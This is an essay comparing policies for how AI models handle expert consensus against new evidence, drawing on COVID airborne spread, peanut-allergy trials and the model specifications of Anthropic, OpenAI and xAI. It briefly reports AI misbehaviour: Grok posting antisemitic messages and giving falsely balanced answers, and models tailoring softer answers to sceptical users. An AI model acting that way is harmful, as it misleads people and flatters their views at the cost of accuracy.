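Consensus can lag behind the evidence. In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. That July, 239 scientists backed an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread, but the WHO's website did not plainly describe spread over longer distances indoors until the spring of 2021. A model that repeated the WHO's position throughout 2020 would have misled people, while one that reported what specialists thought would have described a serious dispute from July at the latest. The case therefore counts more against deferring to an official body than against deferring to specialists. The CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism is a more recent reason to distinguish official positions from specialist opinion.

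Some delay in accepting surprising findings is also sensible, since many fail when other researchers repeat the work. If only one in five held up, a model that accepted each one on publication would be wrong about most of them.

Outside interests can distort the research itself as well as an agency's website. In 2016 Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz reported, based on archived letters, that an American sugar trade group had paid Harvard scientists for a review published in 1967. The review played down sugar's part in heart disease and blamed fat. This is a strong objection to trusting experts blindly, but weighing the evidence independently would not have helped much. A model that did so using the literature of the time would have included the same review, with no information about who had paid for it. Agreement among researchers with different funders, in different countries,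 offers better protection, and a model can look for it whether it defers to experts or weighs the evidence itself.

### Whether uniform answers slow correction

If millions of people get the same answer from a model, fewer of them may keep testing the alternatives. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this among scientists in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). His simulated researchers choose between two treatments, one of which is slightly better. Each researcher tries whichever looks better so far and shares the results with some or all of the others. When everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck can persuade the whole group to drop the better treatment, and they don't discover the mistake because nobody tests it again. Groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but more often agreed on the better treatment.

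Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. After a large 1954 study found no bacteria in the stomach, most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

The effect is less general than it first appears. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that fewer connections help mainly when the problem is hard because there are few researchers, little data and nearly equal treatments. The model also describes people who run experiments. A parent who follows a chatbot's advice on antibiotics does not stop a trial, but a scientist who lets a chatbot choose a research topic might stop one.

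If a model weighs the evidence for itself and then gives everyone its conclusion, its answers are as uniform as if it had repeated a guideline. It adds only one new opinion, however many people it answers. A model can do more for diversity of opinion by mentioning the serious minority views and what evidence would support them.

### When a model knows something experts do not

AI systems have now refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and shown that the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4, contrary to what many researchers expected. A rule that models must never contradict expert opinion would have suppressed both results.

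These cases support departing from expert consensus only when a model gives a reason that others can check. The systems supplied proofs, which people could check without trusting the source. If a chatbot had called the hypothesis false in 2024 without giving an argument, it would have been right by luck, and its users would have had no reason to believe it. Proofs are rarely available in medicine, but a model can still cite evidence that others can check, such as a large trial published after the latest guideline.

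### Three policies and three questions

These arguments lead to three policies. Supporters of *reporting the consensus* want the model to answer with the specialists' view, because it is the most likely to be right. Supporters of *weighing the evidence* want the model to give its own best estimate, treating the consensus as one important piece of evidence. Supporters of *presenting the main views* want the model to explain each serious position and its support, so that people can decide for themselves.

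Advice on peanut allergy shows how widely the policies can differ just after a discovery. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that children at high risk of allergy avoid peanuts until the age of three. It dropped this advice in 2008 for lack of evidence. In February 2015 a British trial of 640 high-risk infants reported that eating peanut early prevented most peanut allergies. Among those with no sign of sensitivity at the start, 13.7 percent of the children who avoided peanut were allergic to it at five, compared with 1.9 percent of those who ate it. American guidelines adopted early introduction in January 2017.

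| Question | Report the consensus | Weigh the evidence | Present the main views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | No. | No. Large studies have found no link. | Specialists agree that they don't, and large studies support them. |
| In March 2015, should high-risk infants eat peanut early? | Guidelines don't recommend a particular age. | Probably, going by one large trial. | Guidelines take no side, but a new trial strongly favours it. |
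| What pairs the electrons in cuprate superconductors? | Physicists don't agree. | Perhaps a magnetic mechanism, with low confidence. | Several mechanisms have support, magnetic ones among them. |

The policies lead to the same answer on vaccines as long as the model presents views in proportion to their support. On peanuts, a model that reported only the consensus would have withheld the most important evidence available to parents, though one trial is weak support for advising every parent. By 2017, a model following any of the three policies would have recommended introducing peanuts early. On cuprates, the consensus answer is correct but not very informative, and a model's own estimate is useful only if the model's confidence is about right.

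### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic trains its models on a long statement of the values and behaviour it wants. That statement, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), mostly favours weighing the evidence. It asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when that conflicts with the position of a government agency or an official scientific body, and to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". It also counts deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty.

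Claude can follow this guidance and still give experts a great deal of weight, as a calibrated judge usually would. The phrase "good reason" doesn't specify how strong the contrary evidence must be. On the peanut question, the passage on official bodies would allow Claude to go beyond the guidelines in March 2015, but it doesn't specify how confident Claude should be.

Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to offer balanced perspectives "where relevant" and to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that nudging them could have an outsized effect on society, including "a homogenization of views". They add that Claude may still call some claims false. Elsewhere in the constitution, they reserve balance mainly for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear, and they ask for plain answers where the evidence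 is clear.

Claude may answer within a framework that is clear from context, for example by explaining what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot. By the same reasoning, it could explain what doctors advised in 2006 without presenting that advice as current.

The online edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* covers the company's general-access models but not all its specialised ones. It also warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

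### What OpenAI asks of GPT

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI) describes the new version as organised around five values, two of which bear on expert opinion. According to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and facilitating human agency means helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves.

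林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that objectivity remains a strong default for OpenAI's models. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing their preferences. A model that gave softer answers about vaccines to people who seemed sceptical would break this rule. In Timoneda's audit, GPT-5.5 came close to following it, while Grok did not. 林 adds that OpenAI accepts its models do not yet fully meet the new standards.

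The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec explained objectivity in more detail. It asked the model to describe the significant views, especially those backed by reliable sources, to explain how much support each has, and to give each one space in proportion to that support, which guards against false balance. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rule as "user-level", meaning a user can override it.

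The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, in May 2024, was more reluctant to contradict people. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat. The model mentions the scientific consensus once and, when the user objects, replies that it isn't there to persuade anyone. OpenAI said it was unsure whether this was ideal. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* includes the criticism that persuasive writing does not become neutral by ending with a reminder that people can believe what they want, and that a model should be open about what it thinks. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

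Choosing which views and facts to include is itself a judgement. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* calls it naive or disingenuous to suggest that "important context" can be separated from controversy. This objection is fair for many political questions, where people disagree about which facts matter, but it is weaker for advice about peanuts, because almost any sensible account in 2015 would have included the new trial.

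Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the October version of the spec similar in philosophy to the old one. His main complaint is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A case where expert consensus is changing would be a good one to add.

### What xAI asks of Grok

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change had made its chatbot bring up South African politics in unrelated conversations. The published prompt for Grok's replies on the social network X told it to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. It also named truth-seeking and neutrality as core beliefs.

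In July 2025 xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all sides when a question involved current events, subjective claims or statistics. It also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims from the X prompt within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages. Later that month xAI added that Grok's answers should come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of xAI, Elon Musk or earlier versions of Grok.

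These instructions tell the model to weigh evidence independently and search for many viewpoints. They also start from a distrust of mainstream sources that Anthropic and OpenAI do not ask for. Distrust of the press need not extend to scientific reviews, but a short prompt leaves the model to make that distinction. If a model treats a climate review and a lobby group's blog as opposing sides of a dispute, looking for sources on all sides will produce false balance. Grok has given falsely balanced answers, though nobody has shown that the prompt caused them.

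### What the US government requires

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

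The order does not mention expert consensus or make an agency's statements the standard for truth. A model that contradicted the CDC's new page on vaccines and autism could therefore comply with its wording. But the buyer is part of the same government as the CDC, and a cautious supplier might worry about how an agency would interpret "truth-seeking". The order covers only models sold to federal agencies, although a developer may prefer to sell everyone the same model.

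The Office of Management and Budget turned the principles into purchasing rules on December 11, 2025. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures. They must write the principles into new contracts, collect documents such as the supplier's usage policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report answers that break the rules. These requirements are mostly about information, and they don't specify which answers are correct. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, to serve as a main criterion when the Department of Defense buys models. Whoever writes such a benchmark has to decide what counts as an objective answer to a disputed question.

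### What a test should count as correct

A test written in March 2015 might have ten questions like the one about peanuts, where strong new evidence has appeared but guidelines have not changed. Suppose one model gives the guideline's answer to all ten, while another gives the answer supported by the new evidence to eight and the guideline's answer to two. The models would score 10 and 2 if the answer key recorded the consensus, but 0 and 8 if it recorded the best reading of the evidence, so the choice of answer key would reverse their ranking.

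The choice of policy would hardly affect scores on a test of long-settled questions. It matters most for questions where the consensus changed recently, which are also the ones models do worst on. Some apparent errors on these questions may arise because the model and the tester follow different policies.

Another problem with an answer key based on the evidence is that someone has to weigh that evidence, and a tester who is not a specialist is no better qualified to do that than the model. Testers could wait and use the next guideline as the key, but this would also reward lucky guesses. If the policy is to present the main views, the key has to list the views an answer must include and roughly how much support each has. A model that mentioned only the guideline, or only the trial, would get partial marks.

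Developers can also test a model against their own rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported in 2025 that the company's models followed the Spec significantly better on a set of test prompts than its best system from the previous May. A high score on such a test shows that a model behaves as its developer intended, but the model may still give outdated answers.

Testers can avoid much of the difficulty by asking two questions. The first is "What do current guidelines recommend?", and testers can look up and date the answer. The second is "How likely is it that introducing peanut early lowers the risk of allergy?", which asks for the model's own estimate, and testers can score that against later reviews. If the model gives the same view both times, it may be deferring to the experts or it may agree with them. If its answers differ, later evidence will gradually show whether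 it was right to depart from consensus.
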